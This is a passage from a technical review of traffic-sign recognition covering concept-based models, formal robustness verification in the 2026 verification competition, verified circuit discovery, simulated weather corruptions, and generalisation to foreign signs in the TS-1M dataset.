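*CARE* (2022) combines both approaches. One network predicts the class, 20 others each check for one attribute, and 58 logical rules connect their outputs. Of these, 44 connect attributes with classes, such as "octagon implies stop sign", and 14 connect attributes with each other, such as "octagon implies polygon". Each rule *f* has a weight *w*, and the probability of a set of outputs is proportional to

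exp(Σ *w*_f × *f*),

where *f* is 1 if the outputs satisfy the rule and 0 if they break it. With a weight of 2, for example, satisfying a rule makes a set of outputs e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as an otherwise identical set that breaks it. An attacker who wants a stop sign to pass as a speed limit therefore has to fool the octagon network as well. Calculating these probabilities exactly takes too long for large sets of rules, so *CARE* trains another network to approximate them. This makes the final answer harder to trace than in Chen and colleagues' model.

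*CARE* uses only 12 of the 43 GTSRB classes, including one of the 15 warning triangles and three of the eight speed limits, so there are far fewer similar signs to distinguish by their attributes.

The benefit on signs was still small. *CARE* measures certified accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that no change up to a given size would alter the answer. For changes of size 0.4, certified accuracy on signs rose from 83.3% with the best competing method to 84.4%. On animals, with 1,590 rules, it rose from 36.0% to 61.8% for changes of size 2.0. The animal results improved steadily as the researchers added attributes. The gain on signs may be small because they have few attributes to check against each other.

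### What becomes easier to check

The case for concept models is that people can examine each step separately. They can read the list of attributes before training, measure how often the model gets each attribute wrong, and look up which attribute caused a particular error. With an ordinary network, they may know only that it confused two classes.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the error of the whole model is limited by the errors of its parts:

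total error ≤ colour error + shape error + symbol error + text error + 2 × circuit error

Error here means the average distance between the predicted and true probabilities. If each attribute has an error of 0.1% and the circuit is perfect, the total error is at most 0.4%. The proof assumes that the attributes are enough to determine the class, and that they are independent of each other once the image is known. Traffic signs fit the first assumption well, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the second may limit the model or encourage it to learn false connections.

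Not every measure of transparency is informative. Chen and colleagues find the combination of attributes that contributed most to each correct answer and check whether it matches the labels. The match was close to 100% on GTSRB, which they take as a sign that the model reasons reliably. But in the version whose rules come from the labels, each class has only one valid combination, so a correct answer can only come from the correct combination, however the recogniser arrived at it.

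### Does "octagon" mean octagon?

The most serious objection to concept models is that an attribute may carry hidden information about the class. Every image of a class has the same attribute labels, and GTSRB has only one octagonal class, so the labels "octagon" and "stop sign" mark exactly the same images. A recogniser could learn to output "octagon" when it detects the word STOP, and no accuracy score on GTSRB would reveal this.

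The same is true of "120" in Chen and colleagues' list, since only one class has that text. Their recogniser identifies the whole number in a single step, so the hardest part of reading a speed limit remains unexplained. Heidemann and colleagues use separate digits, which are harder to detect just by recognising the class, because their module for the digit 1 has to respond to both 100 and 120 signs.

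In a more extreme case, *CARE* trains a network for each of the 85 animal attributes in AwA2, including non-visual ones such as "fast". A still photograph doesn't show how fast an animal can run, so the network for "fast" probably has to recognise the species. Chen and colleagues removed non-visual attributes from their version.

Experiments on signs also provide evidence of the problem. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* altered sign images to make the recogniser misread one attribute, and the recogniser's accuracy on the other attributes also fell sharply. The paper proposes that the recogniser had learned connections between attributes. For example, all diamonds in the dataset have the colour label "white", so a recogniser might use the diamond shape to predict the colour. The evidence isn't conclusive, because changing the pixels that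 show one attribute could also obscure another.

The paper's remedy was to add images during training that were altered to attack one randomly chosen attribute at a time. Attacks on one attribute then did much less damage to the others. This makes the attributes more independent, but it doesn't prove that each one has its intended meaning.

Fine-tuning on class labels could make the problem worse, because it rewards the recogniser for any attribute values that lead to the right class. With rules from labels, this stage raised the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' model on GTSRB from 99.85% to 99.94%, a gain of about four images. In a safety application, it might be better to accept about four more errors and keep the attributes closer to their labels. Heidemann and colleagues avoid the issue by training every module separately.

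Simulated signs that break the usual conventions, such as a blue octagon or a disc with the word STOP, would provide a more direct test. A recogniser that had learned shape, colour and text separately should still identify each attribute correctly, although it might fail just because the signs look unfamiliar.

### Who writes the list?

Another objection is that researchers write the attribute lists by hand, and their lists differ. Chen and colleagues have no value for yellow, and the follow-up paper labels the yellow priority-road diamond "white". Heidemann and colleagues include yellow. They also describe the no-entry sign as having a horizontal bar, while Chen and colleagues call its symbol a slash. Such choices can make a model's explanations misleading even when it classifies the signs correctly.

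Brunner and colleagues consider the manual list of attributes the main drawback of their method. They suggest taking attributes from existing knowledge bases or learning them from data, and expect learned attributes to improve performance but be harder to interpret. Heidemann and colleagues prefer attributes defined by experts, because those learned automatically may not match human ideas. Writing a list for 43 German signs is manageable, but it is much more work for a dataset like ZOD, where one class can contain several national designs.

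### Animals and faces

Chen and colleagues' results show how much the approach benefits from the design of road signs. On the animal photographs, their better version made almost twice as many errors as the ordinary network. The version with rules from labels did far worse, probably because an animal can have several values for one attribute (a zebra is both black and white). The simple rules poorly represent the many valid combinations that result.

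Their experiment with photographs of celebrities shows a different difficulty. They defined 127 artificial classes by combinations of facial attributes, so the attributes completely determined the class, as they do with signs. The concept model still reached only 33.7%, and the ordinary network 37.0%. The attributes included "attractive" and "high cheekbones", which are much harder to recognise consistently than a red border.

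A concept model therefore needs classes that follow from the attributes, and attributes that are easy to see and agree on. Road signs meet both conditions because their designers wanted drivers to recognise them quickly. The equal accuracy on GTSRB shows that an interpretable model doesn't have to be less accurate, but it gives little reason to expect the same result in medicine, where experts may disagree about what an image shows. Chen and colleagues hope that more detailed attributes and more complex rules will narrow the gap on harder tasks.

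*CARE*'s large gain on animals suggests that attributes can be useful even when they don't fully determine the class. But *CARE* also uses an ordinary classifier, so its answer may depend on information that none of the attributes describe.

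## Proofs about small traffic-sign networks

Accuracy scores and attribute checks cover only the images tested. A verifier, a program that analyzes a network mathematically, can cover every image within a stated distance of a photograph. In an annual competition, researchers use verifiers to try to determine whether small changes to an image can alter a traffic-sign network's answer. A 2026 paper uses a verifier to check whether part of a traffic-sign network behaves like the whole.

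### What a verifier tries to prove

Take a photograph *x*₀ that a network assigns to class *c*. Another image *x* counts as near if none of its colour values differs from the photograph's by more than *ε*. The network is robust at *x*₀ if it assigns every such image to the same class:

*y*ᶜ(*x*) > *y*ʲ(*x*) for every other class *j* and every *x* with |*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for all *i*

Here *y*ᶜ(*x*) is the network's score for class *c*, and *i* runs over all colour values in the image. GTSRB has 43 classes, so the verifier has to compare *c* with 42 others.

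A 30 × 30-pixel colour image has 2,700 values. If each can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, there are 3²⁷⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10¹²⁸⁸, which is too many to test one by one.

The property can hold even when *c* is the wrong class. If a network classifies a 20 speed-limit sign as 70, a proof of robustness guarantees that it will still classify the sign as 70 for every perturbation the proof covers.

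### A two-unit network, worked by hand

Most verifiers combine two techniques: calculating bounds and splitting the problem into cases. Both are visible in an invented network that tells a 60 sign from an 80 sign by a single number *x*, the change in brightness of one pixel, which may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The network has two units. Each applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

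*a* = ReLU(*x*)
*b* = ReLU(−*x*)
margin = 1.5 − *a* − *b*

The margin is the score for 60 minus the score for 80. It is 1.5 for the original photograph, and the verifier has to prove that it stays positive.

1. Bound the units. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1.
2. Bound the output. The margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This proves nothing, because the bound is negative. It isn't a counterexample either, because *a* is 1 only when *x* = 1 and *b* is 1 only when *x* = −1.
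3. Split into cases. If *x* ≥ 0, then *b* = 0 and the margin is 1.5 − *x*, which is at least 0.5. If *x* ≤ 0, then *a* = 0 and the margin is 1.5 + *x*, again at least 0.5.
4. Combine the cases. The margin is positive in both, so the proof is complete.

Now suppose the constant is 0.9 instead of 1.5. At *x* = 1, the margin is −0.1 and the network outputs 80. One counterexample like this is enough to disprove the claim, so some verifiers search for one before they attempt a proof.

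The third possible outcome is a timeout, which leaves open whether the network is robust. A timeout can happen because each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases to check, so 20 such units can produce about a million cases and 40 about a trillion.

Better bounds make some splits unnecessary. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition in 2025 and 2026, bounds each unit by straight lines instead of fixed numbers. In the example, *a* ≤ (1 + *x*)/2 and *b* ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. Because both bounds depend on the same *x*, it cancels out when the verifier adds them, leaving *a* + *b* ≤ 1. This proves that the margin is at least 0.5 without any splitting. The bounds are looser in large networks, so α,β-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lines and splits units where necessary, using a graphics card for speed.

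### Forty-five questions about German signs

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The traffic-sign task by Eraşcu and Postovan uses three binarised networks, in which almost every parameter is either −1 or 1. Each of these parameters needs one bit of memory instead of the usual 32, so a million of them fit into about 125 kB. Binarised networks therefore suit small computers that have to save energy.

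| Input size in pixels | Parameters | Parameters that are not binary | Accuracy on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,775,264 | 2,368 | 96.45% |
| 48 × 48 | 905,120 | 832 | 95.28% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.54% |

For each of the three networks, Eraşcu and Postovan randomly picked three GTSRB test images and set *ε* to 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, which is 0.4% to 5.9% of full brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This gives 45 instances, each with a time limit of 480 seconds.

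Three of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition solved at least one instance:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vibecheck | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Vibecheck, a newcomer, also came second overall. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The other ten tools solved none of the instances, although four of them had entered every task in the main part of the competition.

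The verifiers proved none of the 45 properties, but at least 36 of the properties are false, so no tool could have proved more than nine.

The counterexamples also show how fragile the networks are. A counterexample for *ε* = 1 also works for every larger *ε*, because the larger ranges contain the smaller ones. A photograph with no counterexample at *ε* = 3 would therefore have none at *ε* = 1 either, and both instances would be unsolved. At most nine instances are unsolved, so this can be true of at most four of the nine photographs. The other five or more have a counterexample that changes each colour value by at most 3 steps out of 255 (own calculation). A person would hardly notice such a change, unlike the much larger ones that Dankworth and colleagues allowed.

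The task description doesn't mention excluding photographs that the network already misclassifies. If the property requires the correct class, such a photograph fails at every *ε* because it fails even when unaltered. For the network with 81.54% accuracy, the chance that three randomly picked photographs include at least one of these is about 46%.

The task has existed since 2023, but its results are hard to compare across years because the rules have changed. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits. In 2026, the altered image had to lie strictly within the permitted range, and the organisers tolerated only tiny rounding differences in the network's output. Some counterexamples from 2023 or 2025 might therefore not have counted in 2026. The number of competing tools also grew, from the seven that Kaulen and colleagues list for 2025 to 13 in 2026.

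### Why binarised networks are hard to verify

Binarised networks replace ReLU with the sign function, which outputs −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Suppose a verifier has bounded a unit's input between −0.01 and 0.01. A ReLU unit would then output between 0 and 0.01, but a sign unit could output either −1 or 1. If a unit in the next layer adds 100 such outputs, its input could vary over a range of 1 with ReLU and 200 with the sign function.

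Straight-line bounds don't help much, because they have to span the whole jump from −1 to 1 however narrow the input range is. To remove the uncertainty, the verifier has to split the unit into two cases, and the network may have a great many units whose inputs are close to zero.

The sign function also makes counterexamples harder to find with projected gradient descent. The function is flat on both sides of the jump, so a tiny change to its input usually doesn't change its output, and the attack has no gradient to follow. This may explain why SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that combines this attack with straight-line bounds, found 1,007 counterexamples in the main part of the competition but none for traffic signs.

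Proofs become much easier when developers train a network with verification in mind. Another task in the 2026 competition used classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs, trained so that a verifier's bounds stay tight. One of them classified 83.54% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.04% stayed correct under any change of up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, classified 57.19% correctly, with 35.49% proven to stay correct, so guarantees against larger changes came with considerably lower accuracy on unaltered images. The competition has no sign classifier trained in this way. *CARE* obtained guarantees for signs, but for only 12 classes.

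The number of parameters does not alone determine how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an older photograph classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these properties let only one pixel change, which makes them far easier to prove than properties that let the whole image change. Four tools solved all 39 instances for a detector of Chinese traffic signs, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. The detector has about 100,000 parameters, but only two inputs vary.

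### When is a proof a proof?

Verifiers can have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but people normally discover a wrong claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. To discourage wrong answers, the competition deducts 150 points for each one and awards 10 points for each correct answer.

The penalty applies only if somebody detects the error. In a task with small vision transformers, the tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, whereas α,β-CROWN claimed 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. However, the task's designers had already removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the task may therefore not expose faulty verifiers.

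Another task contains counterexamples designed to be hard to find. On this task, the organisers penalised eight answers from the tool NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every tool to output its proof so that a separate program could check it.

### Circuits with a guarantee

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses α,β-CROWN to find circuits. Researchers usually find a circuit by switching off some components of a network and checking whether the output stays similar on sample images. However, the circuit may match the full network on those images but not on slightly different ones.

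This can happen in the two-unit network. In the original photograph, *x* = 0 and *b* = 0, so removing *b* has no effect. But at *x* = −1, removing *b* raises the margin from 0.5 to 1.5. If the permitted difference is 0.5, the circuit without *b* passes a check on the photograph alone but is rejected by a verifier.

Hadad and colleagues define a circuit as robust if its score for the correct class differs from the full network's by at most *δ* for every image within *ε* of the given photographs. They turn this into a question that an ordinary verifier can answer:

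1. Copy the network, and set the output of all components outside the circuit to zero in the copy.
2. Feed the same image into the original and the copy. Together they form a single network, with 43 + 43 = 86 outputs for GTSRB.
3. Let every colour value vary by up to *ε*, and ask whether the two scores for the correct class can differ by more than *δ*.

They call this a siamese encoding. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its filters one by one, from the later layer to the earlier one. It removes a filter only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit is still robust.

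The GTSRB network has 48 filters in two convolutional layers. The researchers searched for 129 circuits, three for each class, and based each one on three correctly classified test images. They set *ε* to 0.001 and *δ* to 5.0. For comparison, they ran the same search without a verifier, checking the difference in scores only on the three images themselves.

| | Search on the images only | Search with proofs |
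|---|---|---|
| Average number of filters kept | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| Robust circuits | 27.6% | 100% |
| Average time per circuit | 0.11 seconds | 991 seconds |

The 27.6% leaves out 1.6% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time, and corresponds to 35 of 127 circuits (arithmetic).

The 100% figure follows from the method, because the search never removes a filter without a proof. The circuit sizes are more informative, because robust circuits needed less than one extra filter on average. The ordinary search could therefore have found robust circuits of nearly the same size, but it usually picked ones that weren't robust. The search with proofs took about 9,000 times as long as the ordinary search.

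### How bad are the circuits that fail?

The ordinary search removes filters as long as the difference in scores stays within 5.0, so it probably often stops just below the limit. A circuit with a difference of 4.99 on the photograph and 5.01 on a nearby image then counts as a failure, just like one whose output changes completely. A search with a limit of 4.9, or one that also tried a few altered images, might find robust circuits much more often with little extra computation. Comparing the verifier with such a search would show more clearly what the proofs add.

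An experiment on handwritten digits suggests that the criterion greatly affects how many circuits count as robust. Hadad and colleagues found that 19.2% of the circuits from the ordinary search were robust when they limited the difference in scores, and 73.0% were robust when they instead required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up.

The score criterion also doesn't guarantee that the circuit gives the same answer as the full network. Suppose the full network scores 12 for a speed limit of 60 and 9 for a speed limit of 80, while the circuit scores 8 and 10. The scores for 60 differ by 4, which is within the allowed difference of 5, but the full network outputs 60 and the circuit outputs 80.

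Setting the removed filters to zero may also be unrealistic, because some filters may never output zero on a real image. Hadad and colleagues therefore tested a second guarantee, in which the removed filters take any of the values they could have on images near the photograph. For GTSRB, they allowed changes of 0.005 and a difference in scores of 2.0. Only 38.0% of the circuits found with zeros and 40.5% of those found with average values met this requirement. The provable circuits were again only slightly larger, with 34.3 filters compared with 32.6 and 33.4, but each took about 48 minutes to find.

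### What the circuits explain

A circuit of 30 filters still contains 62% of the network's filters. The search also never removes units from the fully connected layers, which combine the filters' outputs into class scores. These layers hold 98% of the network's parameters (arithmetic), although some of their inputs become zero when the search removes a filter. The search finds filters that suffice for three photographs, but it doesn't show what any filter detects or how the network recognises stop signs in general.

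The list may also be longer than necessary. Suppose one filter adds 6 to the score and another subtracts 6. Removing either one changes the score by more than 5, so the search keeps both, although removing them together would leave the score unchanged. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search avoids this problem if adding components to a robust circuit never makes it fail. They also show that a combination of their two guarantees has this property under certain conditions. Their experiments on finding the smallest circuits used only digits.

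The most serious limit may be that *ε* is so small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, an *ε* of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step in an ordinary image file with 256 levels. Saving any permitted image in such a file would round it back to the original photograph.

This makes the failures of ordinary circuits more striking, but it also means the guarantee for GTSRB covers almost no visible variation. The researchers tried larger values of *ε* for this guarantee only on other networks. In an aircraft taxiing network with eight filters, the average circuit grew from 6.1 filters at *ε* = 0.001 to 7.9 at 0.01. In the digit network, it grew from 14.5 of 34 units at 0.005 to 28.8 at 0.05. For larger changes, the only provable circuit may be nearly the whole network.

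### From 273,000 parameters to 138 million

The published layers of the GTSRB network add up to 448 + 4,640 + 262,272 + 5,547 = 272,907 parameters. VGG-16 has about 500 times as many.

| Network | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123 of 200 instances |
| GTSRB network in the circuit experiments | 273,000 | Provably robust circuits for very small changes |
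| Binarised GTSRB networks | 0.9–1.8 million | No proofs for 45 instances |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Proofs for all 18 instances, some with a single changing pixel |

Despite the success with VGG-16, researchers might not be able to find provable circuits in it. Its standard design has 4,224 filters, so the search would need 4,224 proofs instead of 48, and each proof would involve two copies of the network. At the GTSRB network's average of about 21 seconds per filter, the search would take about a day, but each proof would probably take much longer because VGG-16 is far larger.

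According to Hadad and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits still rely on samples or approximations. These methods are the practical option for large vision models, since verification remains limited for state-of-the-art networks. They let researchers study circuits in more capable models, but without a guarantee for images they did not sample. Hadad and colleagues expect their own method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve.

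### What lies outside the pixel bound

Even the largest range in the competition, 15 steps out of 255, leaves out most changes that matter on the road. A black sticker on a white sign changes the pixels it covers by 200 steps or more. Darkening an image by 10% lowers a value of 200 to 180, a change of 20 steps. Moving the sign sideways by one pixel turns some red pixels along the edge of the ring white. Rain, dirt and a new sign design also fall outside the range. Most of the images inside it contain random-looking noise that a camera would be unlikely to record.

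Raising *ε* doesn't solve the problem. At *ε* = 128, every photograph can be changed into the same uniform grey image. The network can assign that image to only one class, so it can't be robust at photographs of two different signs.

Each proof also applies to only one photograph. Even if verifiers had proved a network robust on all three of its photographs, that would show with 95% confidence only that the network was robust on more than about 37% of such images (0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37).

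Verifiers can handle other kinds of change if somebody describes them mathematically. One task in the 2026 competition concerns camera movements in indoor scenes. The best tools found 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples for its 100 instances, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

Another task puts a second network, which generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, in front of the classifier. The verifier varies that network's settings instead of individual pixels, and six tools solved all 72 instances. A similar approach might work for rain on traffic signs, but the proof would cover only the rain that the network can generate, and researchers would have to check how well that matches real photographs.

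## Laboratory tests with degraded, foreign and altered signs

Proofs of robustness cover every image within a narrow range of pixel values, but fog, a foreign design or a sticker changes the image far more than that. Researchers study these larger changes by testing networks on sample images. These tests don't guarantee how a network will handle other images, and their results depend on how the researchers made or chose the samples.

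### Adding fog, blur and glare by computer

Photographing the same signs in clear weather and in several densities of fog would take a very long time, so researchers usually take clear images and add the fog by computer. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives typical formulas, which it applies to whole driving scenes rather than sign crops. For fog, a program mixes every pixel value *I* with a pale, cloudy pattern *M*:

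*I*′ = (1 − *α*) × *I* + *α* × 255 × *M*

The opacity *α* varies between 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose a sign's red ring has a brightness of 60, the white disc inside it has 200, and *M* is 0.8 in that area. With *α* = 0.6, the two values become 146 and 202. The contrast falls from 140 to 56, but the ring is still there, and a network could learn to read signs through this fog. Glare does more damage because the program adds a bright spot. Every pixel at its centre reaches the maximum of 255, so no training can recover a digit there.

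For motion blur, the program replaces each pixel with the average of 15 to 34 pixels in the same row. The same blur affects small signs more than large ones. In a ZOD frame, a speed limit sign 50 m away is about 22 pixels wide, so the strongest blur would smear it over more than its own width, while a sign 200 pixels wide would probably stay readable. Two studies with the same blur setting are therefore comparable only if their signs are about the same size in pixels.

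Researchers often reduce the results to a single number. *MoireDB* (2025) describes the usual procedure for general photographs, which is to average the results for 15 types of corruption into a "mean corruption error". The average can hide a serious weakness. A classifier with an error rate of 5% on each of 14 types and 80% on fog would have a mean error rate of only 10%.

Real photographs of bad conditions avoid doubts about the simulation, but they have problems too. The GLARE dataset (2023) contains road scenes with real sun glare. Huang and colleagues found that the glare is mostly in the sky and not on the signs, so the cropped signs given to a classifier may show little of it.

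### Identical raindrops on three designs

An early study, *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, used simulated images to compare pictogram designs in a way that would be impossible with real photographs. The researchers took 14 photographs of signs on Austrian motorways and replaced the pictograms with those of 24 classes, each in three designs: the current Austrian one, the German one, and a proposed Austrian one that should be easier for people to read. They then applied one of ten corruptions, such as noise, blur or rain, to each image and lowered its resolution to one of five levels to simulate distance.

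Every damaged image existed in all three designs, down to the same raindrops, so any difference in accuracy between designs had to come from the pictograms. The researchers made 756,000 images and trained 108 networks, each on one design. The networks generalised poorly to the other designs, and the researchers warn manufacturers to take special care with small differences between pictograms.

The five levels affect only the resolution, so the study can't show how accuracy changes as rain gets heavier. All test images of round signs came from one photograph and its mirror image, and the same was true of triangular signs. An unusual camera angle in either photograph could have affected the results for every class of that shape.

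### Snow and rain at five levels

The most detailed recent figures on graded weather are not for GTSRB but for CURE-TSR, a dataset of about 2.2 million images in 14 classes. Its images come partly from Belgian video and partly from a game engine, and they include 12 kinds of simulated problem at five levels. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained a small network on the 19,610 undamaged training images and tested it on 3,334 images for each level of snow and rain. They compared several ways of preparing the network:

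- **Adversarial training** adds images with small, deliberately harmful pixel changes of up to 8 steps out of 255.
- **AugMix** adds images that blend several standard edits.
- **Generated weather** adds images from a second network that has learned to produce snow or rain. The researchers either picked this weather at random or searched for the version that confused the classifier most.

These are the accuracies at the worst level, averaged over five training runs:

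| Training | Heavy snow | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged images only | Below 70% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training | Below 70% | 54.0% |
| AugMix | About 55% | 29.7% |
| Generated weather, random | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Generated weather, most confusing | 75.8% | 62.8% |

Moderate snow did little harm. At the second level, even the network with adversarial training classified 96.6% of the images correctly.

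In heavy rain, the network trained with AugMix was about half as accurate as the one given no special training. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues say that methods like AugMix rely on hand-made edits, which can't imitate the structure of real weather. This explains why AugMix might not help, but not why it lowered accuracy so much. They also replaced AugMix's usual loss function, so the standard version might have done better.

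The networks trained on generated weather had an obvious advantage, since their training images imitated the weather in the test. Surprisingly, networks trained on milder, second-level rain did better in the heaviest rain, at 66.1% (random) and 70.2% (most confusing), than those trained on the heaviest rain itself, at 59.2% and 62.8%. Perhaps the heaviest rain hides so much of the sign that the network learns little from it, but the researchers did not test this.

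*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also used CURE-TSR to test whether training on mildly degraded images prepares a network for more severe degradation. For haze and shadow, the advantage of training with a generator over ordinary training grew as the degradation became more severe. For rain, there was almost no advantage. The ordinary networks had probably trained on some mild rain as well, which could explain why they performed almost as well.

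Heavy rain also made the networks overconfident. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AugMix had a calibration error of 54.6 percentage points in heavy rain. If the network was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 84% while only 29.7% of its answers were correct (own calculation). With generated weather, the calibration error was 20 to 22 points, which is lower but still too high for a car to rely on the stated confidence.

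Sielemann and colleagues found a much smaller drop in robustness under motion blur for a network trained on GTSRB. But they used a different measure on different images, so blur isn't necessarily less harmful than rain.

### Discarding doubtful images

A car can also use several frames, or ignore a bad one. In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) simulated 13 types of camera failure on images from GTSRB and two other sign datasets. Three networks classified either a single frame or a short sequence of frames showing the same sign. They were significantly more robust to damaged frames when they used sequences. This result depends on having such sequences, which a dataset with one picture per sign can't provide.

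In *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition: Are We Finally There?*, Atif, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) simulated camera failures on two public datasets and compared five strategies, including training on damaged images, removing noise, and detecting images that the classifier is likely to misread. The detectors discarded a very large fraction of the images that would have caused errors, but they could also discard images that the classifier would have read correctly. The researchers conclude that detectors can make sign recognition more reliable.

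Suppose, for example, that a classifier misreads 50 of 1,000 images, and a detector discards 90% of those and 10% of the other 950. That leaves 5 errors among 860 images, so the error rate falls from 5% to 0.6%. But the detector has discarded 140 images, and the classifier would have read 95 of them correctly. A classifier alone always gives an answer, so adding a detector that sometimes withholds one reduces what Atif, in an earlier thesis, calls availability.

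Losing 14% of the frames may not matter if the next frame is clear. But in steady rain, the detector might discard every frame of a sign, and the car would behave as if the sign weren't there.

The accuracy figures in these tests also weight all errors equally. Gao and colleagues graded every possible confusion between GTSRB classes from 0 to 2, with 2 the most dangerous. They give a 1 to reading a limit of 20 as 30, and a 2 to reading 20 as 50 or 60 as 20. Applying these grades to a corruption test would show whether rain mostly causes the milder confusions.

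### Which classes do two countries share?

A test on foreign signs must first identify the classes that the datasets share. GTSRB shares 23 of its 43 classes with the Belgian dataset that Eraşcu and Postovan used, and only 15 with the Chinese one. Their accuracies of 88.17% on the Belgian signs and 81.50% on the Chinese signs therefore show how well a network trained on German signs classifies foreign signs that have a German equivalent, not the full range of signs on Belgian or Chinese roads.

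A network's accuracy can be much lower on all foreign signs than on the classes shared with its training set. If shared classes make up 60% of the signs on a foreign road and the network classifies 90% of those correctly, it classifies 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of all signs correctly. It misclassifies all of the 40% outside the shared classes because it has no correct label for them.

The Belgian and Chinese scores also come from different selections of classes, so they don't show which country's signs are harder to classify. The 15 Chinese classes might, for instance, include more speed limits, which are easy to confuse. Comparing countries only on the classes they share solves this problem but leaves fewer classes to test. According to Zhao and colleagues, an earlier benchmark for transfer between regions combined ten datasets and kept only 46 classes.

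### TS-1M: 454 classes from around the world

Zhao and colleagues built TS-1M to cover more of the signs missing from such benchmarks. They merged published datasets, including GTSRB and Mapillary, with collections from the internet and checked all 454 resulting classes by hand. They combined classes with the same meaning but kept signs separate if they differed in number, direction or type of vehicle.

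The dataset has 1,267,558 images, 1,033,947 for training and 233,611 for testing. These figures include altered copies, which the researchers added to enlarge the collection by about 30%, so roughly 975,000 images are originals (own calculation). Most of the copies are rotated, shifted, brightened or changed in similar ways, and a fifth are blurred or noisy.

The researchers put each original image and its copies in the same part of the dataset. They don't mention doing this for different images of the same physical sign, although GTSRB alone contributes 30 images of each sign. Some test signs may therefore also appear in the training set, which would make the scores on the main test too high.

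They compared 19 models from three families. Ten were supervised, meaning that they had first learned from labelled photographs. Five were self-supervised and had first learned from unlabelled images, for example by filling in hidden parts. The other four were vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. One of these, CLIP, compares an image with a written description of every class and picks the best match, while another, LLaVA, writes out the name of the sign. The researchers then trained all the models further on TS-1M. These are the accuracies for a selection of them:

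| Model | Family | Full test | Held-out datasets | Rare classes | Small images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Supervised | 92.6% | 89.0% | 83.8% | 87.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | Supervised | 92.7% | 89.0% | 80.9% | 87.9% |
| ConvNeXt | Supervised | 94.3% | 91.4% | 87.8% | 90.9% |
| MAE | Self-supervised | 91.6% | 87.6% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| SimMIM | Self-supervised | 94.0% | 90.8% | 87.1% | 90.0% |
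| BLIP | Vision-language | 94.5% | 90.0% | 88.2% | 91.8% |
| LLaVA | Vision-language | 94.1% | 90.4% | 86.6% | 89.3% |
| CLIP | Vision-language | 95.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 93.1% |

CLIP was the most accurate in all four tests. The self-supervised models varied so much that, as a group, they had no clear advantage over the supervised models.

### Reading signs from a country left out of training

Zhao and colleagues held out ten datasets and retrained every model for each one. They excluded the held-out dataset from training and, in nine cases, all other images from the same region. The tenth dataset, Mapillary, is worldwide, so it has no single region to exclude.

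The best model on GTSRB in this test reached 94.97%, slightly less than the 95.68% reached in the 2011 competition by the simple linear classifier, which had been trained on German signs. The comparison is rough because the models in the new test probably had to choose from many more classes and may not have been tested on exactly the same images. Still, it suggests that training on about 39,000 local images can improve accuracy more than fifteen years of better networks and a million images from elsewhere.

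The test may also be easier than deploying a car in an unfamiliar country. The researchers list regions mostly by country, so a model tested on German signs had probably trained on Belgian and Polish ones, which look similar because all three countries follow the Vienna Convention. A supervised network can't recognise a class that appears only in the region left out of training. Accuracies were around 90%, so most test images must have belonged to classes that also occur in other regions.

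CLIP had the highest accuracy on all ten collections except GTSRB. Its lead was largest on Polish signs, with 97.2% compared with 84.6% for ResNet50. Zhao and colleagues say this is consistent with a benefit from linking images to text, but that the models also differ in design, earlier training data and adaptation method.

The Polish results suggest that the earlier training data may matter more. BLIP also links images to text, but reached only 86.2%. LLaVA, which uses an image network from CLIP, reached 95.7%. CLIP was trained on a huge collection of web images, and the researchers' exclusions did not apply to it. That collection probably included many Polish signs, and possibly some of the public test images.

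### Rare signs, small signs and written rules

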